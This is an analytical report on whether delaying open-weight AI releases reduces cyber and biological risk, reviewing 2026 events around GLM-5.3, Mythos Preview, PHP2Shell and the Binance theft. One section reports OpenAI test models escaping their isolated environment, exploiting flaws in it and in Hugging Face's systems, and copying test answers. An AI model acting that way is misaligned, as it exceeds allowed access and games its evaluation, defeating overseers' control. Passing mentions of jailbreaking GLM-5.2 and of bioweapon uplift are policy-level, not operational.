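Judging by the figures, each month of delay helps with respirators and disease monitoring. A hospital with respirators for half its staff can protect that half, and a city with a working monitoring site benefits even if the next city has none. Delay helps most with a vaccine for a named virus, because a few months could cover everything up to the first trials, but only if somebody has chosen the virus and paid for the work.

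A short delay seems least useful when the adaptation is a new broad-spectrum drug. Suppose the drug is ten years away and there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses a released model to start a pandemic. The 1% is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure. The chance of at least one such attack before the drug arrives is about 9.6%, and a six-month delay reduces it to about 9.1%. That is a small part of the risk, but half a percentage point matters a lot when an attack could kill millions of people.

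Encryption is an intermediate case, because a delay helps while standards are being rolled out but hardly helps before they exist. For elections, the date of the vote matters more than the pace of reform. A delay could be very useful if it pushes a release past polling day, but otherwise it will usually add little.

A short delay can still help a long programme if the work begins before the release, as in the simple numerical model of delay. Starting the work a month earlier shortens the unprotected period by as much as releasing the model a month later. For work that takes years, an early start can save far more time than any delay a developer has so far managed. The US government issued its DNA screening policy 15 months late, more than twice the six months OpenAI gained by holding back GPT-2.

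## What happened after a highly capable hacking model became downloadable?

In the 14 weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026, there was no disaster like those some people had predicted. Attackers used more software flaws than the year before, and in October a run of critical flaws forced many organisations to make emergency repairs. But published accounts of that autumn's best-known attacks don't attribute any of them to GLM-5.3. Advocates of delay can credit the months of preparation for the lack of a disaster, while critics can argue that the threat was never large.

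| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives it only to selected partners |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| 17 October | First attempts to attack websites through new flaws in PHP |
| 21 October | PHP's developers publish the patch |
| Late October | Hackers steal about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance |
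| 4 November | Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Mid-November | The number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 passes 100,000 |

### What people predicted

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects three warnings about Anthropic's Mythos Preview and similar models. When Anthropic announced the model, it warned that the fallout from the spread of similar models "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. On 9 April, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that anyone attacking with Mythos Preview would have "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) against nearly every program in use, and that "it would be chaos." A day later, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got the model, "it would be an actual disaster."

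*Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) described the feared outcome as a wave of attacks that took down banks, power grids, hospitals or water systems. On 28 April, Chmura made the more modest forecast that attackers would probably exploit known but unpatched flaws in widely used software more often over the following months, which would raise the risk of large disruptions and data breaches.

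The warnings turned to open-weight models after GLM-5.2 came out. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, an essay on Joshua Sax​e's Substack, predicted that criminals would only occasionally need to supervise teams of AI agents as they broke into a network and extended their access. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

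Events have tested only some of these predictions. Wiblin and Mowshowitz described what would happen if attackers got Mythos Preview itself when defenders had barely started to prepare. Attackers got a comparable model almost five months later, so a quiet autumn doesn't show that either of them was wrong about April. Chmura predicted what would actually happen in the following months, so events can confirm or contradict that forecast.

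### Lambert's claim that an April release would have been fine

The first weeks after the release brought warnings but no obvious disaster. In September, Arghire (2026) reported in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that attackers had exploited a flaw in GitLab, software that programmers use to store and manage code. The flaw let outsiders read any file on a GitLab server. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) cited experts who thought established security controls could largely contain the threat from AI. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, though defenders could use it too.

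On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, wrote that he saw "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, which he regarded as the open-weight model that had reached Mythos Preview's level. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought such a leak would have caused more incidents and harmed society, but by accelerating existing trends rather than creating a step change in risk. In his view, people who warned about open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction that these models would cripple computer infrastructure, and it would probably prove wrong.

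Events in September are weak evidence of what would have happened in April, because by September Glasswing's partners and other companies had spent months repairing their software. GLM-5.3 therefore faced better defences than a leaked Mythos Preview would have. Lambert's evidence supports his conclusion only if those repairs made little difference, and he and the advocates of delay disagree about that. His evidence also covers less than six weeks, which is a short time in which to expect a disaster.

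### Black October

Two weeks later, critical flaws began to appear so quickly that people called the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight problems from about a week, including one in which someone posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat.

The worst was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP that let an attacker take control of the computer running a website. By one estimate, they affected more than 70% of the internet. An audit had found one of them in 2024, but PHP's developers set it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to use it in an attack. In October 2026, the security companies Calif and Wiz built working exploits with help from closed OpenAI and Google models.

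PHP's developers wanted to keep the flaws secret until a patch was ready. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose company, Chainguard, was among those told in advance. On 16 October, Lorenc heard only that something was coming in PHP. That night his team found the same flaw by giving a leading model the prompt "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Details then leaked, and the developers brought the patch forward by a day. Chainguard published its own fixed versions about six hours before the agreed time.

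Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came on 17 October, four days before the patch, and that mass activity began soon after the patch. Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP.

Much of the visible disruption came from defenders protecting themselves. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reports that 32 British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution. The Internet Archive saw attacks and also went offline, but was running again within a day. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for old versions of PHP, and models running on their own machines to simulate attacks. The notes to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast of 25 October, link to an update from the security analyst John Hultquist, with the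 summary that PHP "hasn't caused a disaster yet".

In the same week, GitLab disclosed a maximum-severity flaw that had been in its software since 2014 and let an outsider run programs on a server without logging in. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 30 October that hackers had used it against the developers of Alpine Linux, a free operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes this as an attempt. Alpine's developers rebuilt the server and found that upgrading GitLab alone had not fixed the flaw in Ruby, the programming language GitLab depends on. Other organisations could easily have made the same upgrade and assumed they were safe.

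Black October shows that defenders had left very serious flaws in place more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It is much weaker evidence about open weights, because closed models found the PHP flaws and nobody has established what the attackers used. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, Calif and Wiz could still have found the same flaws, and the details could still have leaked.

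### Lambert's reconsideration and the replies

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it", and stressed that he is not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was clearly the right word. It suited people who already expected AI to bring hard times, but it understated the problem to everyone else. He wrote that the software industry would have to adopt a new way of working, at great expense. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new era of instability in cybersecurity without exaggerating.

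Lambert still argues that an exploit is only one part of an attack. For example, a criminal using Epoch AI's attack on Firefox would still have to get people to visit the malicious web page. He also thinks open models provide some balance by helping defenders. The Internet Archive's simulated attacks are one example of how a model on a defender's own machine can help.

Lambert's October claim had drawn what he called a "barrage of feedback", some of it reasonable. Critics objected that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered with the quotations from April. He added that what the public and the federal government had heard mattered as much as the exact words. He considers Mowshowitz's prediction more reasonable than the others, and says the chaos has so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

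Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the PHP flaws could have done enormous damage, and he compares them to the Y2K bug. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so programmers spent years correcting them before 2000. Little broke, and some people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

Lambert's revised position is easier to defend, but it is less useful for deciding whether a developer should wait. *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly expects criminals with open-weight models to cause billions of dollars in damage that society would survive. It contrasts these criminals with a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win. With such an AI, waiting for visible harm would be fatal. But even survivable damage can be worth preventing. A delay of a few months could be worthwhile if it prevented a few billion dollars of damage, even though no power grid would have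 failed without it.

### How many flaws did attackers use?

The French technology site Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's total of recorded security flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase from 2025 to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

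The steady share implies that attackers used about twice as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025. For 2026, 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400. For 2025, the same share of a total below 50,000 is fewer than 700. If AI had only added obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the share should have fallen by about half. Chmura therefore seems to have been right that exploitation would increase, although the figures don't show how many of the flaws already had a patch when attackers used them.

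They also don't show how much damage the attacks did. One flaw in PHP can expose more people than hundreds of flaws in rarely used programs. Most of the period covered was before 28 August, so GLM-5.3 can't be responsible for the whole increase. Some of it may have come from the disclosures, because attackers can learn where to look from each published flaw, whatever tools they have.

### The Binance theft

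The largest theft of the autumn came at the end of October. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) identifies the suspected thieves as a North Korean group. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

People disagree about whether this makes the theft an AI attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal points out that the tool belonged to Binance. Segal considers the tool the only new element and thinks the thieves could have done everything else without AI. If Segal is right, the theft shows the danger of giving an AI tool access to valuable systems, which is a different problem from criminals downloading a model that can hack.

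The timing also makes GLM-5.3 an unlikely cause. Its weights had been public for only two months, so preparation that took several months probably began before anyone could download them. North Korean state hackers are also among the attackers a delay would affect least, since they have other ways to get capable models. As Lambert notes, hackers have been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years, so another theft, even a huge one, is weak evidence of a new kind of danger.

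### Did the head start work?

The head start probably prevented some attacks. When a software maker fixed a flaw and its customers installed the patch before 28 August, people who downloaded GLM-5.3 could not use that flaw to attack those customers. These fixes were concentrated in products such as browsers and operating systems, which nearly everyone uses and large companies maintain.

But if the head start had been very successful, the flaws in PHP should have been fixed, since PHP is among the most widely used software in the world and its developers had known about one of the two flaws since 2024. The flaw in GitLab was 12 years old. Maintainers of other free software had also fixed only a small part of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. If GLM-5.3's users did little damage, early repairs can explain that for at most some of the software.

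Preparation may also have helped in ways that a count of repairs doesn't measure. By October, many defenders had practice using models to find flaws and write fixes, which is how the Internet Archive recovered so quickly. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency security teams were under strain, and takes it as a sign that the system was working.

### Was the danger overstated?

Some researchers doubted from the start that Mythos Preview added much. The security company AISLE found that openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, including some decades-old ones. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models. If attackers had most of the capability before April, that would help explain why GLM-5.3 changed little.

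AISLE's test was much easier than a real search because its researchers gave the models the specific pieces of code that contained the flaws. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and proving that it leads to a real exploit. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought smaller models might match Mythos Preview's results, but only for someone with more technical skill and better tools. Mythos Preview's advantage over smaller models therefore matters most for unskilled attackers.

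The danger could also be smaller than it looks because many attackers don't need a better model. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* compares AI to better lock cutters and the internet to a public bike rack where some bikes have strong locks, others have flimsy ones, and many have none. A thief who can take an unlocked bike gains little from a better cutter. Similarly, a criminal who can break into hundreds of companies through old, unpatched flaws has little reason to spend thousands of dollars looking for a new one.

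This would explain why ordinary crime hasn't changed much, but it is less reassuring for organisations with good security, because theirs are the defences that a more capable hacking tool would get through. The essay on Saxe's Substack argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, and that a private AI agent could transform their work by helping with many tasks at once. Criminals would need time to reorganise around such a tool, so an autumn with little change in crime doesn't refute that prediction.

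### Is the harm still to come, or hard to see?

Fourteen weeks is a short time for criminals to adopt a large new model and plan serious attacks with it. Mowshowitz describes a conference in mid-October where many people expected the internet to become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. That means by some point between April and October 2027, so the forecast hasn't failed yet.

An earlier leak of hacking tools shows that the wait between a release and an attack can vary. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. The WannaCry attack used one of them in May 2017, nine months after the first publication but only about a month after the group released that exploit. A finished exploit is easier to use than a model that first has to build one, so a longer wait for GLM-5.3 would not be surprising.

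Investigators may also be missing attacks that have already happened. When someone runs GLM-5.3 privately, no developer has a record of their requests, and investigators usually can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it. According to Lambert's podcast notes, some companies also sell access to open models with the refusals removed. These companies may have little interest in reporting their customers.

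If investigators had a 1% chance of identifying GLM-5.3 in each attack that used it, there would still be a 37% chance that they missed it in all of 100 attacks. The real detection rate is unknown, but if it is anywhere near this low, we can learn very little from the lack of attributed attacks. The firmest evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do in an attack still comes from research, such as Epoch AI's work on Firefox and Irregular's controlled tests. In separate tests, Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne, which could make it less dependable for criminals too.

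Not every large disruption should be counted as a hidden attack. On 20 October, the day before the PHP patch, a power failure at a Google Cloud site in London interrupted services at Lloyds, HSBC and Royal Mail. Anyone who predicts delayed harm should also name a date by which they expect it, because otherwise no quiet period could count against the prediction.

### Why the record can't settle it

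The three explanations may all be partly true. They differ mainly in what they imply would have happened if someone had published Mythos Preview's weights in April.

| Explanation | After a release in April 2026 | In 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The head start worked | Much more harm during the summer | Little harm from models at this level where people made repairs early |
| The danger was overstated | About as much harm as GLM-5.3 has done | Little harm even where nobody made repairs early |
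| Harm is slow to appear or hard to attribute | Serious harm starting to show by the end of the year | More harm, and more attacks that investigators trace to open-weight models |

The April release didn't happen, so nobody can observe its effects. Comparing the number of attacks in the months before and after 28 August doesn't isolate the effect of GLM-5.3 either, because over the same period closed models improved, other companies published capable weights, and defenders searched for flaws more intensively than ever before.

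Researchers could partly reconstruct the missing case by testing GLM-5.3 on software as it stood in April. Old versions of open-source programs are still available, so they could compare how many working exploits the model builds against the April versions and the late August versions. If it succeeded 40 times on the old versions and 10 times on the newer ones, repairs would have removed three-quarters of the opportunities. If it succeeded 40 times and then 38, the head start would have achieved very little for those programs. The researchers would have to keep the model from looking up flaws published since April, and exclude any it had learned about in training. The test would measure what attackers could have done with the model, but not how many would have tried.

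Monthly figures on exploited flaws would also help if someone separated the products of companies with early access to Mythos Preview from other products. If attacks on those companies' products increased much less than attacks on other products after August, that would suggest early access protected them. Because Anthropic's partners include large companies with good security teams, the useful comparison is how much each group's figures changed, not which group suffered more attacks.

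To better attribute attacks to downloaded models, investigators would need to look for evidence of those models. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) suggests that Congress could respond to failures in AI companies' own testing by requiring reports of AI incidents. A similar rule for serious cyberattacks could require investigators to report whether they found model weights or an agent's logs on any computer they seized. Even a few dozen such reports would show whether criminals are using downloaded models, and how soon after a release they start.

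## What does a delay cost, and who pays?

Nobody knows how much harm the head start of 2026 prevented, but some of the losses from waiting are easier to observe. Most fall on people who would have used the model well, such as defenders without early access, researchers, and companies that want an alternative to a few closed developers. The developer also loses out if its customers move to a rival that doesn't wait.

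### Defenders without early access

On 11 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally stop dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found and exploited flaws in it and in Hugging Face's systems to copy the answers to the test from Hugging Face's database.

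Hugging Face's investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they first tried closed models through commercial interfaces. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They finished in hours work that would usually take days, and none of the passwords and keys in the log left the company.

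Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights only 25 days before the break-in. If Z.ai had waited two months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model. The delay wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the attacking models were OpenAI's.

This is a good example of the harm a delay can do, but it has been exaggerated. By Hugging Face's own account, its monitoring system detected the intrusion, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, helped afterwards to work out what had happened. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported instead that Hugging Face could only detect the intrusion by using the Chinese model. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.1, scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2 (Louie, *GLM-5.2 Closes Most of the Open-Weight Gap in Ten Weeks*). Analysing a log is probably easier than building an exploit,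 so an older model might have managed it with more mistakes. Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need one.

Closed developers could prevent much of this harm by giving verified defenders access to a less restricted version of their models before any emergency. That would have solved Hugging Face's problem. But defenders can lose this kind of access suddenly. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation. Days later, the US export directive ended that access. When the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 again on 26 June, it limited the release to a small group of large American companies and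 agencies. It lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. A European defender who had relied on that access would have gone without it for over two weeks, whereas nobody could have withdrawn a model the defender had already downloaded.

Defenders may also be able to do more with older models than they expect. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that the security firms Vidoc and AISLE got results comparable to Mythos Preview's by running several older open-weight models in parallel on the same software. If so, defenders outside Project Glasswing lost less by waiting. But attackers could have used the same method, so the restriction also protected people less. Both effects are probably smaller than *Model Panic* suggests, because AISLE had pointed its models to the code that contained the flaws.

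### Researchers who need the weights

Some safety research cannot be done through an interface. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations have to read its weights, and those who test whether its safeguards survive further training have to change them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter against broad restrictions, argues that open weights let many more people examine a model's behaviour and develop safeguards. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, expects that losing open models would reduce safety research and that the loss would be hard to reverse. Neither source gives figures.

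At the pace of the GLM-5 releases, a six-month delay would keep researchers roughly two or three versions behind the newest model, while a two-week delay would hardly affect them. GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after GLM-5.1, and the weights of GLM-5.3 followed about ten weeks later. An older model is good enough for many questions, but someone studying a new dangerous ability needs a model that has it, and that research is the most useful to have before a release.

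Developers can share the weights with vetted researchers during the delay, as Pilz and colleagues recommend. More broadly, *Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading developers to release small "analog" versions of their models. Outsiders could then study how a developer builds its models without getting the full abilities of the largest one. This would work best for general questions, because a small version may lack the ability that led the developer to delay release.

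A delay can also help research on safeguards for open models. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes attempts to train models without harmful data and to make them resist tampering, though a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every attack. Developers have to build these protections into the weights before publishing them, because a better method found later can't protect the copies people already have.

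### Who gains from keeping models closed?

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. She also sees a case for treating the technology as a public good. If only a few companies offer the most capable models, those companies can decide who uses the models, for what and at what price.

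The July letter makes a similar argument. Its signatories say that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud providers and chip makers, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure. The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this argument, since it began inside OpenAI, a closed developer, whose employees didn't notice for several days, as Perrigo reports.

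Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was the best-known supporter of this view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was its best-known critic. OpenAI and Google signed the letter after its publication, but Anthropic didn't. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and denied ever supporting a ban. He wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals. He wants compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The argument continued into the autumn, when Huang questioned Amodei's warnings at a White House meeting (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*).

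Huang and Amodei both opposed a ban and disagreed mainly about what should justify a restriction. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei would allow a model to be restricted based on a test result, before it had harmed anyone. He also thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

Both companies have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say this could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Nvidia sells chips, and Lambert explains that it would rather have many customers than a few large ones that might design their own. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open'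 Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) carries a Financial Times report in which a senior figure at an AI company says Huang wanted models to become commodities so that Nvidia would keep its dominant position. These motives are a good reason for independent testing, but they don't show that either argument is wrong.

A delay of a few months probably concentrates power only slightly, because earlier open-weight models remain available and companies can keep using them to compete. Repeated or unpredictable delays would do more damage, because investors might stop funding open models. Lambert thinks these are crucial years for open-model companies to find customers and revenue, and that this part of the industry would be much easier to destroy than to rebuild. A developer therefore risks irreversible harm both by waiting too long and by publishing too early. Still, funding may matter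 more than timing, and the market could become more concentrated without any restriction on releases. After Huang resigned in November, a venture capitalist told the Financial Times that a less generous Nvidia could leave "a much more concentrated world of model providers".

Amodei's proposal tries to limit this burden by exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and by testing closed models too. But a closed developer can pass a test by putting a classifier in front of its model, while an open-weight developer can't rely on one. The same test could therefore delay open models much more often. This would reflect a real difference in risk but still give closed developers an advantage.

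### When only some countries' developers wait

If American developers wait and Chinese developers don't, people who want an open-weight model will use a Chinese one. Many already do. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026) calls Chinese companies the global default for open-weight AI. It attributes this largely to price, and to American companies releasing open models too irregularly for other businesses to plan around. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) says the spread of Chinese models may change which countries depend on which for technology. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries.

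The move may also make users less safe. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. Several also wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. Resistance to hijacking may be improving, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which normally limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that companies given this protection commit in return to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation.

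This could fit well with a short delay. Defenders would know roughly when to be ready, and the evaluators could hold back a dangerous model. The difficulty arises when a model fails its evaluation just before its scheduled release. If failures can postpone releases indefinitely, businesses again have to guess when models will come out, but if models are always released on schedule, the evaluation achieves nothing. Companies also have to find the trade attractive enough to accept. Many don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

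Whether a delay drives users away depends on which developer waits. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, users who needed a model to build exploits had no equally good open-weight model to download. If an American developer's model trails the best Chinese ones, delaying it would give defenders no extra time, and its users could switch to a Chinese model. The risk of losing users is therefore a strong argument against a delay by American developers alone, but a weaker one against a delay by whichever developer is ahead.

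### Who uses the time?

Organisations with the most security staff are usually best able to use a delay. Project Glasswing's early partners included some of the world's largest technology companies. Hospitals and local governments depend on old equipment and small technical teams, and most of them would need much longer to adapt.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. A hospital may not benefit from a new defence until long after a technology company has installed it.

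Hugging Face had engineers who could put a downloaded model to work within hours, so it would have lost something if the weights had been withheld. A hospital without security engineers loses little while the weights are unavailable, but it is in danger once attackers have them. Early access to a model wouldn't help it much, because it needs someone to install its updates, replace its oldest equipment and keep the rest off the internet.

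Shops and warehouses can be exposed in the same way. In autumn 2026 a cyberattack overheated the fridges at hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires. Nobody has publicly tied the attack to an AI model, but it shows how much damage hackers can do to a business whose managers hardly think of it as running computers.

Hospitals benefit indirectly from the work of large companies. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer. But suppose a software company needs one month to prepare and a hospital needs twelve. After a three-month delay, the company has been ready for two months and the hospital has done a quarter of its work. Making everyone wait until the hospital finishes would be very expensive, so paying for extra help for the hospital would usually be better. A government can do this without withholding a model from anyone,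 though the hospital still needs time to use the money.

A delay can also give some countries more time to adapt than others. Chatham House argues that US restrictions on foreign access to closed models also shut out allied governments' AI safety institutes, which weakens the evidence and cooperation needed to handle a shared crisis.

A delay without an end date can turn into a ban that nobody openly chose, because some repairs will always be unfinished. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has proposed moving in stages from a monitored interface to open weights, and according to SmarterX, it would widen access only when the evidence supports it. This is sensible, but a developer that is never satisfied with the evidence would never release the weights. The simplest safeguard is to set an end date at the start, as Z.ai did, and require anyone who wants more time to give a reason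 and a new date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. Fixed dates can be too early. A US executive order in June asked companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before release, and Chatham House reports that lobbying had reduced this from 90 days.

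### Comparing a month's harm with a month's benefits

Deciding whether to wait another month means comparing the harm the delay would prevent with the benefits people would go without. Both should include only the effects of releasing the weights. A company that can already use the model through an interface, for example, loses only the extra value of having its own copy. Z.ai's two-week hold therefore mainly hurt people who needed to run GLM-5.3 privately or modify it.

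The costs and benefits of a delay can change from month to month, as defenders finish their repairs or a rival publishes an equivalent model. After a rival's release, the developer keeps losing customers while the delay protects hardly anyone.

#### A strong coding model

Releasing a model that is very good at writing software, and therefore at hacking, brings large benefits immediately. Programmers get cheaper help, and defenders can search private code without sending it to another company. The security firm Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier cybersecurity work. The harms also begin quickly. Within days, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak for hacking. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin said it could help attackers tailor an attack once inside a network.

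Most damage from hacking is recoverable, though attacks on hospitals or power grids can kill people. Defenders can also prevent a good part of the damage within months. This favours a delay of weeks or a few months for a model that is much better at hacking than anything people can already download. GLM-5.3 was such a model because of its ability to build exploits. For a model only slightly better than its open-weight rivals, even a short delay could do more harm than good.

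After the first few months, the harms of waiting longer are likely to outweigh the benefits. By then the easiest repairs are done, a rival will probably publish something similar soon, and some of the defenders who need the model most are still going without it.

#### A model that helps with biological weapons

Few people need unrestricted access to a model's ability to give substantial help with biological weapons. A scientist who works on dangerous viruses can use the model through an interface that checks identities and keeps records. This is inconvenient and excludes some legitimate researchers, but the benefits lost with each month of delay are fairly small.

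The harm could be enormous. If releasing the model created a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, a month of delay would prevent about 8,000 deaths on average. If the chance were one in 100,000 a year, it would prevent about 8. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth, so testing how much the model would help someone cause a pandemic matters more than slightly refining the estimate of benefits.

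Biological defences also improve much more slowly than software defences. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a month of delay in the second year prevents nearly as much harm as one in the first. The comparison would then favour a delay of years, with a regular review and a new end date each time. This is close to the lasting restriction Hendrycks and colleagues want for biology.

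A long wait makes sense only for a model that adds something to what people can already download. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which is already available to download, blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models, and The Next Web reports that it refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Holding back a new model with the same biological ability would prevent almost no biological misuse.

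#### One model with both abilities

The two cases are harder to separate in practice, because a general-purpose model may be good at both coding and biology. If its developer has to withhold the weights for years because of the biology, programmers and software defenders also go without its coding ability for that time. People therefore lose far more from this delay than they would from delaying a specialised biological model.

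Developers might need to delay the coding model only briefly if they removed its dangerous biological knowledge before release. They could leave certain material out of the training data, or use the modular training methods that Anthropic and the company AE Studio have studied, which Amodei considers promising. But people who download the model could try to train the missing knowledge back in from scientific papers, so testers would have to try this before the release.
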